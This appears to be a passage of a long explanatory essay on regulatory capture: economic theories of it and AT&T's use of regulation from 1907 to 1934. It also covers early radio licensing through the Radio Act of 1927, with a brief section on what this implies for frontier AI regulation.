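# How dominant firms shaped the rules of earlier communications technologies, and what that implies for frontier AI

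## How regulation can protect a dominant firm

Regulatory capture is regulation that an industry has consistently steered, by its own action, away from the public interest and toward its own. Accusations of it are common in the history of American telephone and radio companies. These companies have long needed government permission to do much of their business, and since 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has granted or refused it at the federal level. An incumbent, a firm already established in a market and usually the dominant one, has to follow the agency's rules, but it also has the lawyers, engineers and money to influence them. Seven cases from 1907 to 2011 follow, and then three current ones from the regulation of artificial intelligence.

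### Licenses, spectrum and interconnection

A license is government permission that a firm must have before it may operate, transmit or release a product. Licensing often serves a clear purpose, such as keeping unsafe aircraft on the ground. It is also the most direct kind of entry barrier, which is any cost, rule or delay that falls more heavily on new firms than on established ones. Officials can keep newcomers out without banning them by granting few licenses, taking years over each one, or making every applicant prove that the public needs another firm. The Chicago economist George Stigler collected examples from other industries in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944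 to under 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew enormously. Mergers may explain part of that fall, but many truckers still wanted to enter the industry, and by the time Stigler wrote, they were filing more than 5,000 applications a year.

Radio services need a second kind of permission, to use particular frequencies. Two transmitters using the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so governments divide the spectrum (the range of radio frequencies) among users. An allocation reserves a band of frequencies for a type of use, such as broadcasting or mobile telephones, and licenses then assign frequencies within that band to particular firms. According to the FCC's *Frequency Allocation*, the agency keeps its allocations in a table that forms part of its rules. The FCC handles all spectrum except the federal government's own, which a Commerce Department agency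 manages. An allocation can shut out an entire technology without naming any company. If the table has no band for a new service, or only a narrow one, its inventors may be unable to sell a working system lawfully.

Interconnection is the linking of competing networks so that customers of one can reach customers of the other. Eli Noam's *Interconnection Policy* quotes an international definition that covers commercial terms as well as the technical link, and the commercial terms cause much of the trouble. Without a rule requiring interconnection, the larger company decides whether to connect. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Interconnection* rule, a typical modern one, requires each telephone company to connect, directly or indirectly, with the equipment of the others.

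To see why that matters, suppose a town has two telephone companies, Large with 900 subscribers and Small with 100, and a new customer is choosing between them. The table gives the number of people the customer could call.

| | Joins Large | Joins Small | Pays for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interconnection | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Only half of the other network is reachable | 950 | 550 | 1,000 |
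| Full interconnection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a customer values each reachable person at one cent a month, Large's service is worth $9 a month without interconnection and Small's is worth $1. Small would have to charge $8 less to match Large, even if its equipment and staff were better. Each customer who picks Large for this reason widens the gap for the next one. With full interconnection both services are worth $10, and the companies have to compete on price and quality. Interconnection also matters much less to Large's existing subscribers than to Small's. It adds 100 people to the 899 whom a Large subscriber could already call, and 900 to the 99 whom a Small subscriber could call, so Large can refuse it with few complaints from its subscribers.

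Noam finds the same pattern around the world: carriers that do not compete, such as those in different countries, connect voluntarily, while incumbents do not freely offer connections to their competitors. Crémer, Rey and Tirole (2000), in *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet*, modeled the high-capacity networks that carry internet traffic and found that a larger network tends to prefer a poorer connection than its smaller rival does. However, *Interconnection Incentives of a Large Network Facing Multiple Rivals*, which extends their model, shows that a network needs more than half of existing customers to profit from degrading a connection, that even this share may not be enough, and that degrading it can tip the market toward a rival. A firm with a legal duty to connect can still charge a fee so high that it works much like a refusal.

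### Why a firm might want to be regulated

Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though readers have associated the two ever since. Stigler reasoned that the state can compel people, which no company can do, and that an industry with political strength can use this power for its own benefit. The industry could ask for cash, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share, whereas control over entry keeps the gain among the existing firms. His example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. In his account, refiners chose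 the quota because they would have had to split the cash with every new refinery.

Voters tolerate favors to industries because the costs are spread across many people while the benefits go to a few firms. Oil refiners, for example, have much more reason than households to study oil policy. A legislator who denies favors to ten industries makes ten motivated opponents and cannot build a majority from voters who are each mildly annoyed about a different favor.

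Stigler's own evidence only partly supports the theory. In the early 1930s, states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railroads' average hauls were short, which is where trucks competed with them hardest. Haul length, road quality and the number of farm trucks together accounted for half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. A similar analysis of occupational licensing gave results that Stigler called "not robust". One critic at ProMarket cites the famous sentence as the prime example of Stigler overclaiming. The theory is also about whole industries, and dominant firms do not always benefit most from regulation. Stigler expected politics to favor small companies, and the oil quota did so by giving the smallest refiners import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent.

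*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) helps explain how a rule can favor the biggest firm in particular. A dominant firm that tries to ruin competitors by cutting prices loses money faster than they do because it sells more. If it can raise their costs, it gains at once, even if none of them leaves the market. A mandatory product standard can have this effect while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Salop and Scheffman note that firms may even seek costly regulation of themselves, provided that it hurts their rivals more.

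Their model gives a condition for this to pay. Suppose one dominant company competes with a group of small ones that take the market price as given. Let *s* be the dominant company's market share, *e* the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent, and *f* the percentage by which the small companies expand when it does. For a modest cost increase, the price that the dominant company can charge without losing sales rises by

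(increase in the small companies' cost per extra unit) ÷ (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*)).

The dominant company profits if its own average cost rises by less than the market price. Suppose the town's networks are now interconnected and the 100 subscribers are spread over several small companies, so that *s* is 0.9. Let *e* be 0.1, because people rarely give up their telephones, and let *f* be 1. A rule that costs the small companies $4 a month per subscriber then raises the market price by $2. If the same rule costs the dominant company $1 per subscriber, it earns an extra $1 a month on each of its 900 subscribers. If customers are more flexible, with *e* equal to 1, the price rises by only about 36 cents, and the dominant company loses money unless the rule drives the small companies out altogether. Whether a large firm gains from a costly rule therefore depends on the market.

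Regulatory costs that are the same for every company can drive small firms out. A filing that costs every telephone company $9,000 a year comes to $10 per subscriber for a company with 900 subscribers and $90 per subscriber for one with 100. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, who holds a less absolute version of Stigler's view. Established companies can bear the burden of proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the compliance costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman allows that such rules may do good on balance and still weaken competition.

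### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), added that moral campaigners can lend respectability to rules that benefit businesses. Yandle had gone to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics, and found that some company representatives feared the reviewers would get rid of costly rules. The theory's name comes from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, like them because they have no legal competition that day. The two groups need never meet, and the Baptists may be sincere.

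Whether a firm profits from a rule tends to depend on the rule's details. Yandle observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales but would get nothing from a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's best example is a 1977 clean-air law that required every newly built coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. Producers of high-sulfur eastern coal did too, because cleaner western coal had lost its advantage. Yandle advises looking for exemptions for existing firms, stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, and rules that require a specific technology when a limit on the harm would have been enough. Such clauses are good reasons to examine a rule more closely, though an exemption may also exist because rebuilding old plants is expensive.

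### Two forms of capture, and how to recognize them

Stigler described a kind of capture in which regulation keeps rivals out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this entry-barrier capture and distinguish it from corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Their examples include federal banking agencies that used preemption (the displacement of state laws by federal law on the same subject) to block the application of state mortgage laws to national banks. One company can want both kinds of capture, with rules that keep rivals out of its market and light regulation of its own prices. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter think that corrosive capture is now probably more common, since firms today mostly face health, safety and environmental rules that they would like to escape.

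The right remedy depends on the kind of capture. Deregulation may fix a rule that exists to exclude rivals, but in corrosive capture, where firms weaken regulation, it gives them more of what they wanted. The remedy also depends on how much industry influence wastes. Suppose a rule yields benefits of 10 against ordinary costs of 4. If influence wastes another 3, the public still gains 3 and should repair the rule. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If influence wastes 8, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off without the rule or with a new one.

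Before anyone declares capture of either form, Carpenter and Moss ask for three things:

- an account of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- action by the industry, with intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few accusations of capture meet this standard of proof. Carpenter and Moss quote an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and future attorney general, advised a railroad president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows what one well-placed lawyer predicted and is not direct evidence of what the commission did, though writers have offered it as proof of capture for decades. Carpenter and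 Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board probably the closest thing to a complete American case, but even there they find it hard to prove that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy.

A firm's support for a rule is therefore not enough to show regulatory capture. The firm may expect to profit because the rule hurts its rivals, but it may also already comply, fear a harsher rule, prefer one national standard to fifty state ones, or simply agree with the rule's purpose. Profit is weak evidence too, because every regulation leaves someone better off. In one of Yandle's favorite examples, court decisions and regulators closed millions of acres of federal forest to protect the northern spotted owl. Lumber prices soared, and the quarterly earnings of the timber company Weyerhaeuser rose 81 percent. The company had even employed biologists to look for owls on land other than its own. That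 suggests intent, but a charge of capture would still need an argument that protecting the owl was against the public interest, and evidence that the company's efforts helped bring about the closures. An incumbent's opposition is equally weak evidence that a rule is good, because the incumbent may be protecting its profits or may be right that the rule is bad.

Carpenter and Moss accept that the test will miss some real capture. Intent is hard to document, and regulators who have spent years among an industry's engineers may come to share its outlook without anyone having planned it. Insufficient evidence of intent therefore leaves capture unproven but does not rule it out.

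### Frontier AI

The same questions now arise for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Training one takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialized chips. Larger models trained on more data have tended to perform better, so developers keep buying more compute. Governments consider regulating these models because abilities that make them useful might also help someone mount a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon, and because a model acting on its own may do things that its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop. Entry was expensive before any such law existed. Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, and Frazier list the price of compute, the limited supply of chips, the need for data and the small pool of talent as advantages for established companies, although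 they also note how suddenly the Chinese company DeepSeek became a serious competitor once it had enough of these. *Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills proposed in a single two-year Congress and predicts that the largest technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson bases this prediction on Stigler's reasoning about organized interests, and it resembles the one Olney made about the railroads. Whether a particular AI rule amounts to capture is a separate question that depends as much on the evidence of danger as on the lobbying.

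## AT&T accepts regulation and keeps its monopoly, 1907 to 1934

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) headed the Bell System, a group of regional telephone companies that grew out of Alexander Graham Bell's patents. While the main patents lasted, Bell had no lawful competitors. It earned an average of nearly 46 percent a year on its investment and mostly served the business districts of large cities. After the patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of new companies, which the industry called independents, started selling telephone service, often in towns that Bell had never wired. Richard Gabel's *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920* (1969) calls this the fastest growth in the industry's history. The number of telephones had risen by about 6 percent a year in the decade before competition, but it rose by at least 18 percent in every year between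 1895 and 1905 for which Gabel gives a figure. Bell's yearly revenue per telephone fell from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907, and its return on investment dropped to about 8 percent.

By 1907 the independents had almost as many telephones as Bell. The table's figures up to 1912 come from Gabel, and the last row comes from *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, a short history in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast.

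| Year | Telephones in the US | Bell's share |
|---|---|---|
| About 1893 | 0.27 million | 100% |
| 1902 | 2.4 million | 56% |
| 1907 | 6.1 million | 51% |
| 1912 | 8.7 million | 59% |
| 1921 | nearly 14 million | 64% |

In many cities two companies ran separate telephone networks, and customers of one could not call customers of the other. *Universal Service* (Mueller 1997) calls this "dual service", the term used at the time. About 13 percent of subscribers, mostly businesses, paid for both systems. Even they could be better off than before competition. An Indianapolis business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After an independent company arrived, it could pay $94 a year for both systems and reach 21,000.

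Bell also refused to connect its competitors to its long-distance lines, which Gabel considers one of its stronger tactics. In 1899 the independents tried to finance their own long-distance network, but the plan collapsed when their main backer, Peter Widener, withdrew at the request of the banker J. P. Morgan. Mueller thinks the refusal mattered less than historians have assumed. About 95 percent of calls went to places within fifty miles, and by 1910 the independents' own lines ran unbroken from New York to Kansas. A subscriber who needed to call farther away could walk to the local Bell office, as people walked to the post office to mail a letter, though conditions there could be poor. In Middletown, New York, in 1901, a Bell inspector found six people waiting for a long-distance connection in a dark, foul-smelling space less than six feet square.

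The independents did not want to connect with Bell either, at least until about 1910, because each side hoped to win customers by having the larger list of subscribers. In Mueller's account, Bell did more damage by connecting selectively than by refusing. From 1901, and much more freely from 1908, it offered long-distance service to independents in places where it had no exchange (an office that connects subscribers' lines) of its own. Each company that accepted made Bell's network more useful and the rival network less so. According to a newspaper summary, *A. T. & T. Co. Annual Report* (1911), connected local companies ran nearly a third of the 5.9 million telephones that AT&T counted in its system at the end of 1910.

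### Low prices and purchases

*Preying for Monopoly* (Weiman and Levin, 1994) studies Southern Bell, one of the regional companies, from 1894 to 1912. When an independent entered a town, Southern Bell priced below cost, which left even the newcomers that survived with too little income to expand. Southern Bell also built long-distance lines before there was enough traffic to pay for them, which isolated independents in small towns and the countryside and forced them to merge on terms that favored Bell. Mueller rejects predatory pricing as the explanation for the monopoly, but agrees that Bell priced below cost in competitive cities and covered the losses with profits from places where it had no competitor.

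Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, published figures showing that Bell's business rates had fallen by about 47 percent between 1894 and 1909, both in towns with a competitor and in towns without one. He concluded that AT&T's own economies, rather than competition, had lowered prices. Gabel replies that the company achieved nothing comparable while it had its patents. The threat of entry could also explain the equal fall, since an independent could have started up in almost any town. *AT&T's Strategic Response to Competition* (Nix and Gabel 1993) finds that AT&T's managers relied on strategies other than pricing to deter entry. That is compatible with Weiman and Levin's finding, which concerns prices after a competitor had arrived. *Competition in a Network Industry* (David Gabel 1994) argues that predation worked because government regulations and imperfect capital markets kept challengers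 from entering every market at once.

Bell's assets nearly quadrupled between 1895 and 1905, and its need for capital to fund this expansion gave a group of banks led by Morgan and George Baker control of the company. They brought back Theodore Vail, a former Bell executive, as president. Under Vail, AT&T slowed its own construction and bought competitors instead. Growth in the number of Bell telephones fell from 21.5 percent a year between 1895 and 1906 to 9.6 percent a year between 1907 and 1912, but Bell's market share still rose.

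### Why Vail accepted regulation

Before 1907 Bell had opposed regulation. In the annual report for that year, Vail told shareholders that if the telephone business was to have no competition, there should be public control, provided regulators were independent and fair and allowed a reasonable profit. In 1909 he stated the bargain more directly: "if there is to be control, there should be protection". The 1910 report identified the danger as "aggressive competition which covers only that part which is profitable". Vail also wanted regulators to leave management to the company. According to a newspaper article, *For Public Control*, nobody in financial circles had expected so frank a statement.

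Vail had several reasons to make this offer. Many customers put up with two telephone systems because competition kept prices down, so a company that wanted to end competition had to offer some other limit on prices. Bell was already fighting city governments over rates, and some politicians wanted the government to take over the telephones. Gabel adds that Bell's bankers had watched the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator, calm price wars among railroads without taking over their management. In 1910 Congress extended the ICC's authority to interstate telephone service, through an amendment made on the House floor after committee hearings at which nobody had mentioned telephones. Bell made its case for the change informally, and the independents also supported it because they wanted protection from Bell's below-cost prices. Over the next decade 31 states began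 regulating telephone service within their borders. The ICC had its authority over telephones for 24 years and dealt with rates in only four cases, none of them important.

Vail's slogan was "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". Universal service later came to mean affordable telephones for every household, often with subsidies, and many historians assumed Vail had meant the same. Mueller shows from the annual reports that Vail meant a single network on which every subscriber could call every other. Vail objected to competing systems because customers, like the one choosing between Large and Small, had to accept partial service or pay for two telephones. He added that people sometimes need to call someone they have never thought of before, so they cannot know in advance which system they will need.

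Interconnection between the competitors would also have let everyone call everyone. Vail rejected it, arguing that small companies would get the benefit of Bell's subscribers without paying to acquire them, and that many separate companies could not keep their equipment compatible. Both arguments have some merit. But Bell could have ended the division it complained about by connecting with its rivals, and in Mueller's view it deliberately refused to do so until the public accepted a regulated monopoly. In 1912 the president of Bell's company in Kentucky wrote to AT&T that the two systems there would have to compete for several years "until the people there get tired of two systems" and accept a merger with higher rates.

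### The Kingsbury Commitment

By 1913 AT&T faced lawsuits over rates or antitrust in almost every state, and a federal antitrust suit in the Pacific Northwest. Postmaster General Albert Burleson was helping two congressmen draft a bill to nationalize long-distance lines. Then AT&T learned that federal officials would treat its planned purchase of large independent telephone companies in Ohio as an antitrust violation. On December 19 Nathan Kingsbury, a vice president of AT&T, sent the attorney general a letter making three promises, which became known as the Kingsbury Commitment.

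AT&T promised to give up its stake in the telegraph company Western Union. It had bought the stake in 1909, and Vail had become president of both companies the next year. *Telecommunications* (Herring and Gross, 1936) recounts that AT&T had defended the link as a way to save money by sharing lines and offices, while critics feared a single monopoly over all communication by wire. AT&T kept this promise and gave up little in the telephone business, because Western Union had never become a serious rival in long-distance calls.

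AT&T also promised to stop buying independents that competed with it. Bell and an independent were then competing in 1,234 cities and towns, and the promise preserved that competition for a while. AT&T could still buy independents that did not compete with it.

Finally, AT&T promised to connect independents to its long-distance lines. The conditions made this promise much less generous than it sounds:

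- The two exchanges had to be more than fifty miles apart.
- The independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange.
- Each call cost the regular toll plus ten cents, a surcharge two to three times as large as the ones that state regulators usually set.
- Bell's wires and operators had to handle the whole long-distance part of the call, so the independents' own long-distance companies got none of the business.
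- Independent subscribers could call Bell subscribers, but Bell subscribers could not call them.

The letter did not promise local interconnection. An independent's customer in Buffalo still could not call a Bell customer across the street, and the distance rule excluded nearly all calls, since 95 percent went less than fifty miles. The independents celebrated at first because they expected better terms to follow. In 1914 Burt Hubbell, who ran a large independent based in Buffalo, asked without success for connections in both directions, and his complaint to the Justice Department also failed. Mueller finds no evidence that any sizable independent ever used the long-distance offer.

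The ban on purchases was the only part that restrained AT&T's telephone business, and the government soon loosened it. From 1914 the attorney general allowed some mergers of competing local systems. In 1917 the Justice Department agreed that AT&T could buy competitors if it sold an equal number of telephones to independents elsewhere. This kept Bell's total from growing, but it also ended competition on both sides of each trade. According to AT&T's yearly figures, reproduced in History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*, the company bought about 221,000 telephones and sold about 43,000 from 1914 to 1917. In 1918 and 1919, under the trading rule, it sold slightly more than it bought. The Post Office ran the telephone system for a year of that period because of the First World War.

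### The Willis-Graham Act

After the war about 1,000 places still had competing systems. The Kingsbury Commitment and federal antitrust law restricted further mergers, though the independents were as eager to sell as Bell was to buy. Some told Congress they would go bankrupt if they could not merge. Congress responded with the Willis-Graham Act of June 1921. One of its sponsors said that nothing annoyed ordinary people more than having to keep two telephones and still being unable to reach everyone. He preferred a single regulated system even if it cost more.

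Under the one-paragraph statute (U.S. Congress, 1921), companies that wanted to merge applied to the ICC, which had to hold a public hearing and notify the governors and telephone regulators of the states involved. If the ICC found that the merger would benefit the people served and be in the public interest, it issued a certificate exempting the merger from any federal law that made it illegal. The states kept their powers over telephone companies. The attorney general treated the new law as ending the Kingsbury Commitment.

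Many accounts report that the ICC approved 271 of 274 acquisitions between 1921 and 1934. History of Computer Communications attributes the figure to page 48 of a book by Stone, and Broadband Breakfast repeats it without a source. Neither cites the ICC's records, so the exact count is secondhand. An approval rate of almost 99 percent suggests that the ICC seldom questioned a merger. But Bell may have brought few weak applications, since it had learned during the Kingsbury years to win over city governments and local businesses before asking Washington for permission.

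The number of deals is also a poor measure of their size. By AT&T's figures, it bought about 1.12 million telephones from 1921 to 1934 and sold about 151,000, a net gain equal to roughly 7 percent of all the telephones in the country in 1921. Bell's share rose from 64 percent to 83 percent between 1921 and 1939, so purchases probably explain only part of the increase, although every independent it bought also removed a possible competitor. When the independents grew alarmed in 1922, AT&T promised in the Hall Memorandum to buy only where public convenience demanded it or special reasons existed, such as protecting Bell's own property. Gabel observes that these exceptions let AT&T go on buying whatever it liked.

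### Capture, natural monopoly or public demand

The capture test from the previous section requires evidence that the industry acted, and there is plenty for AT&T. Its president publicly asked for protection from competition, its consultants helped draft laws, and its internal letters show that it was waiting for the public to tire of dual service. It is harder to show that the policy went against the public interest.

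AT&T's defenders argued that telephone service was a natural monopoly, meaning that one company could serve the whole market at lower cost than two or more. If so, competition wastes money and regulators are right to stop it. Vail stressed the duplication of poles, wires and switchboards. Gabel finds that the waste was small. Switchboards in 1902 served only 225 lines on average, so two companies lost little by each having their own. A second telephone and its wiring made up about a tenth of the roughly $200 invested per subscriber, and much of the independents' construction was in areas that Bell did not serve. Mueller adds that mergers did not lower rates. The merged company often had no use for the plant it had bought, and it lost the income from customers who had paid for two telephones.

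In Mueller's view, the case for monopoly came from customers, who wanted to reach everyone through one subscription. Hubbell, one of the most able defenders of competition, lost subscribers in Buffalo to Bell, which had almost three times as many, even after he installed fast automatic switching. In Jamestown, where his own company was larger, subscribers left Bell for his company. In 1916 he asked the attorney general to approve a trade in which Bell got the Buffalo area and the independents got Rochester and Jamestown. In Kentucky, 63 percent of voters approved a constitutional amendment in 1917 that allowed telephone mergers. Mueller also points out that state and federal officials had the legal power to block these mergers and usually chose not to use it.

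Los Angeles shows both the strength of this argument and its limits. In 1916 a student asked 150 residents whether they were ever troubled by being unable to reach people on the other telephone system. All 50 businessmen said yes, as did 48 of the 50 professionals and 33 of the 50 housewives. The sample was small, and nobody knows how the student chose it. But in a city referendum the year before, 81 percent of voters had chosen compulsory interconnection, which would have kept both companies. James Barker, the city's engineer, had already concluded that connecting the two systems would cost $400,000 to build and $500,000 to $600,000 a year to run, partly because Bell used operators and its rival used automatic switches. The annual cost came to about $4 or $5 per telephone, or a third of the companies' combined revenue, which the city's low rates had depressed. Barker recommended a merger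 instead, and the city then forced one by refusing to renew Bell's franchise.

Local governments wanted a single telephone system, and interconnection in a large city was expensive. Mueller's evidence weighs heavily against the idea that Bell imposed its monopoly on an unwilling public. But people who wanted one system did not necessarily want one company to own it, and the public made its choice after years in which both Bell and the independents had refused to connect. In 1921 the president of the independents' association told Congress that compulsory interconnection could ruin a company by letting a rival with no long-distance lines take its subscribers. Gabel believes that early interconnection might have produced a more balanced industry, and he considers both sides' refusal a lost opportunity.

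The merged systems did not benefit everyone either. When Buffalo's exchanges combined, the Postal Telegraph company complained that its telephone bill would triple. Four households sharing a $24 line would have paid about $33 more a year if each made one call a day. Medium-sized businesses, which had been paying for two telephones, probably saved money.

Regulators also protected existing companies in places where dual service would have worked. Ohio required a new telephone company to obtain a certificate before it could enter another company's territory. In 1912 the state commission refused one for the village of New Washington, although the applicant offered lower rates and had the village government's support. Such decisions could protect an independent as easily as Bell. These refusals fit the pattern of entry-barrier capture better than the big-city mergers do, since nobody there could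 say that the residents had asked for a monopoly. Even so, regulators may have refused because they sincerely believed that the telephone was a natural monopoly.

Competition had by then left widespread telephone service. AT&T counted 19,550 places with a telephone exchange in 1917, and by 1920 about 86 percent of Iowa's farms had a telephone. Mueller attributes much of this spread to the refusal to interconnect, because each network had to reach more people to attract customers.

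### The Communications Act of 1934

The ICC never became much of a check on AT&T. A congressional committee, quoted in History of Computer Communications, concluded in 1934 that federal regulation of the telephone monopoly had been "nominal", and blamed Congress for giving the ICC too little money. Underfunding could have weakened regulation without any influence by AT&T, though weak regulation suited the company. AT&T's president, Walter Gifford, resisted a stronger regulator, telling senators that he favored federal regulation but opposed a commission that would treat telephone companies as the ICC treated railroads, according to Time's *A.T. & T. v. U.S. Control*.

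The bill that senators considered in March 1934, which the Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce's *Federal Communications Commission* (1934) prints in full, would move the ICC's authority over wires and the Radio Commission's authority over the airwaves to a new agency, the FCC. Interstate telephone companies would have to:

- provide service to anyone who reasonably requested it;
- charge just and reasonable rates, without unfair discrimination;
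- publish their rates and give thirty days' notice of changes;
- set up joint routes with other carriers if the FCC, after a hearing, found these to be in the public interest.

This bill thus left interconnection to the regulator's decision in each case. The law Congress passed that June changed little of the industry's structure. Mueller describes it as a consolidation of existing statutes, and its House sponsor, Sam Rayburn, said it did not change existing law apart from the transfer of authority. The law does not contain the words "universal service." Less than 2 percent of telephone calls crossed state lines, so state commissions still oversaw most of the business. Bell remained dominant until AT&T was broken up half a century later.

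The FCC received the money that the ICC had lacked. In March 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt signed a resolution giving the commission $750,000 to investigate AT&T (White House, 1935). The investigators' findings later became one of Gabel's main sources on how Bell had defeated its competitors.

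## Radio licenses and the broadcast networks, 1927 to 1943

AT&T was also one of the companies that built American broadcasting. In 1920, AT&T, General Electric (GE) and GE's offshoot, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), agreed to pool their radio patents, and Westinghouse joined them a year later (Foust 2000, *Big Voices of the Air*). They expected to sell a service for sending messages between two points, such as a ship and the shore. But in November 1920 Westinghouse opened station KDKA in Pittsburgh to give people a reason to buy its receivers, and by the start of 1923 more than 500 broadcasting stations had licenses.

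AT&T then linked stations over its telephone lines into a network, also called a chain, so that one program and its advertising could reach many cities at once. By the end of 1925 this network had 26 stations. AT&T refused to let RCA build a network over its telephone lines, much as it had restricted independent telephone companies' use of its long-distance lines. RCA used inferior telegraph lines until 1926, when it bought AT&T's radio business and set up the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), which ran two networks, the Red and the Blue. The network that became the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) started in 1927.

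### Hoover's conferences and the failure of the 1912 law

The Radio Act of 1912 required stations to get a license from the Secretary of Commerce, but Congress had written it for point-to-point messages, mostly at sea. Herbert Hoover, who became secretary in 1921, at first put broadcasters on two frequencies, where they interfered with each other. Between 1922 and 1925 he held four conferences of government officials and radio companies to decide what to do about the problem. Foust finds that AT&T, Westinghouse, RCA and GE came to dominate the conferences.

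The large companies wanted fewer and more powerful stations. At the first conference a GE representative said small stations should "learn to keep out of it", and a Westinghouse delegate proposed that 12 to 15 high-power stations provide a complete national service. The companies were less keen on a strong regulator. RCA and AT&T objected to a 1923 bill partly because it would have let the secretary refuse licenses to groups he believed were monopolizing radio.

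Hoover gave the large stations much of what they asked for. In 1922 he created Class B licenses for stations that used at least 500 watts, kept plenty of spare parts and did not play phonograph records, and he gave these stations their own frequency. About 30 stations, most of them wealthy, shared it, while more than 500 shared the other two. In May 1923 Hoover widened the broadcast band and reserved 40 frequencies for Class B. The last conference urged him not to license new stations until the number of stations had fallen. By then, people who wanted to broadcast commonly bought an existing station and asked the department to transfer its license.

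Hoover had no clear legal power to do any of this. In 1923 a federal appeals court ordered him to license Intercity Radio, a New York company that wanted to send wireless telegrams. He had refused because every available frequency would cause interference, and the court told him to assign whichever would cause the least. Then the Zenith Radio Corporation's Chicago station ignored Hoover's order to share a frequency with a Denver station and moved to another frequency. Hoover sued and lost in April 1926. That July the acting attorney general advised that the secretary could not set a station's frequency, power or hours beyond what the 1912 act spelled out (opinion reprinted in Kahn 1984, *Documents of American Broadcasting*).

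Hoover stopped trying to restrict stations and licensed nearly everyone who applied. The number of stations rose from about 500 to nearly 700, many changed frequency as they pleased, and some raised their power five- or tenfold. He could instead have appealed or asked the stations to cooperate. According to *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003), the economist Thomas Hazlett suspects that Hoover let the interference spread to force Congress to act.

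Later in 1926, an Illinois court chose a different remedy. It ordered a newcomer, Oak Leaves, to stay at least 50 kilocycles (five channels) away from the Chicago Tribune's station, which had used its frequency for longer. The ruling gave the older station something close to ownership of the frequency, as if it had been first to settle a piece of land.

### The Radio Act of 1927

In December 1926 Congress passed a resolution denying any private claim to own a frequency, and on February 23, 1927, President Calvin Coolidge signed the Radio Act. The act created the Federal Radio Commission, which the FCC replaced in 1934. The commission had five members, one from each of five regional zones, and could classify stations and set their frequencies, power and hours. It was to grant a license when this would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase Congress borrowed from the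 law on public utilities and did not define. Companies that unlawfully monopolized radio could lose their licenses. The act also barred foreign control of stations and, with AT&T in mind, the combined ownership of radio and wire systems.

Scholars still disagree about why Congress chose to license radio frequencies rather than let people own them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the choice was a mistake. Officials thought the government had to hand out frequencies because they were scarce, but Coase replied that almost everything in an economy is scarce. Nobody can use a field as a wheat farm and a parking lot at the same time, and the usual solution is to let someone own the field and sell it to whoever values it most. He proposed selling frequencies at auction, which the United States began to do in 1994.

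Hazlett showed in 1990 that Congress knew about the idea of owning frequencies and rejected it. He explains the Radio Act of 1927 as a bargain in which large broadcasters agreed to serve the "public interest", the regulator kept newcomers out in return, and politicians gained influence over a powerful new medium. In *Herbert Hoover’s Radio Malware Turns 90*, he adds that the Commerce Department's first-come rule had kept good order until the courts intervened. Foust's account of more than 500 stations crowded onto two frequencies suggests that this order mostly benefited the large stations, at least in 1922.

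Moss and Fein accept Hazlett's correction of Coase but give another reason why Congress chose licenses over private ownership of frequencies. Members of Congress feared that a few owners would control political speech. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas pointed out that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, someone could still start a new one, but if it bought every radio station, nobody could start another because the number of stations was limited. Senator James Couzens asked what would stop a company from buying up Chicago's stations one at a time. Private ownership would have ended the interference without addressing that danger. Moss and Fein compare private ownership to a market for votes, which would end any shortage by letting people who cared most about an election buy the votes of people who cared least.

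Moss and Fein acknowledge that speeches can disguise motives. But some parts of the act are hard to explain as favors to incumbents. The ban on foreign control left incumbents with fewer possible buyers for their stations, and the clauses on monopoly threatened the largest incumbents. Congress had also started work on the law months before the Oak Leaves ruling, which weakens the claim that the ruling prompted it. Hazlett's explanation fits the commission's later decisions better than it fits the act.

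### General Order 40

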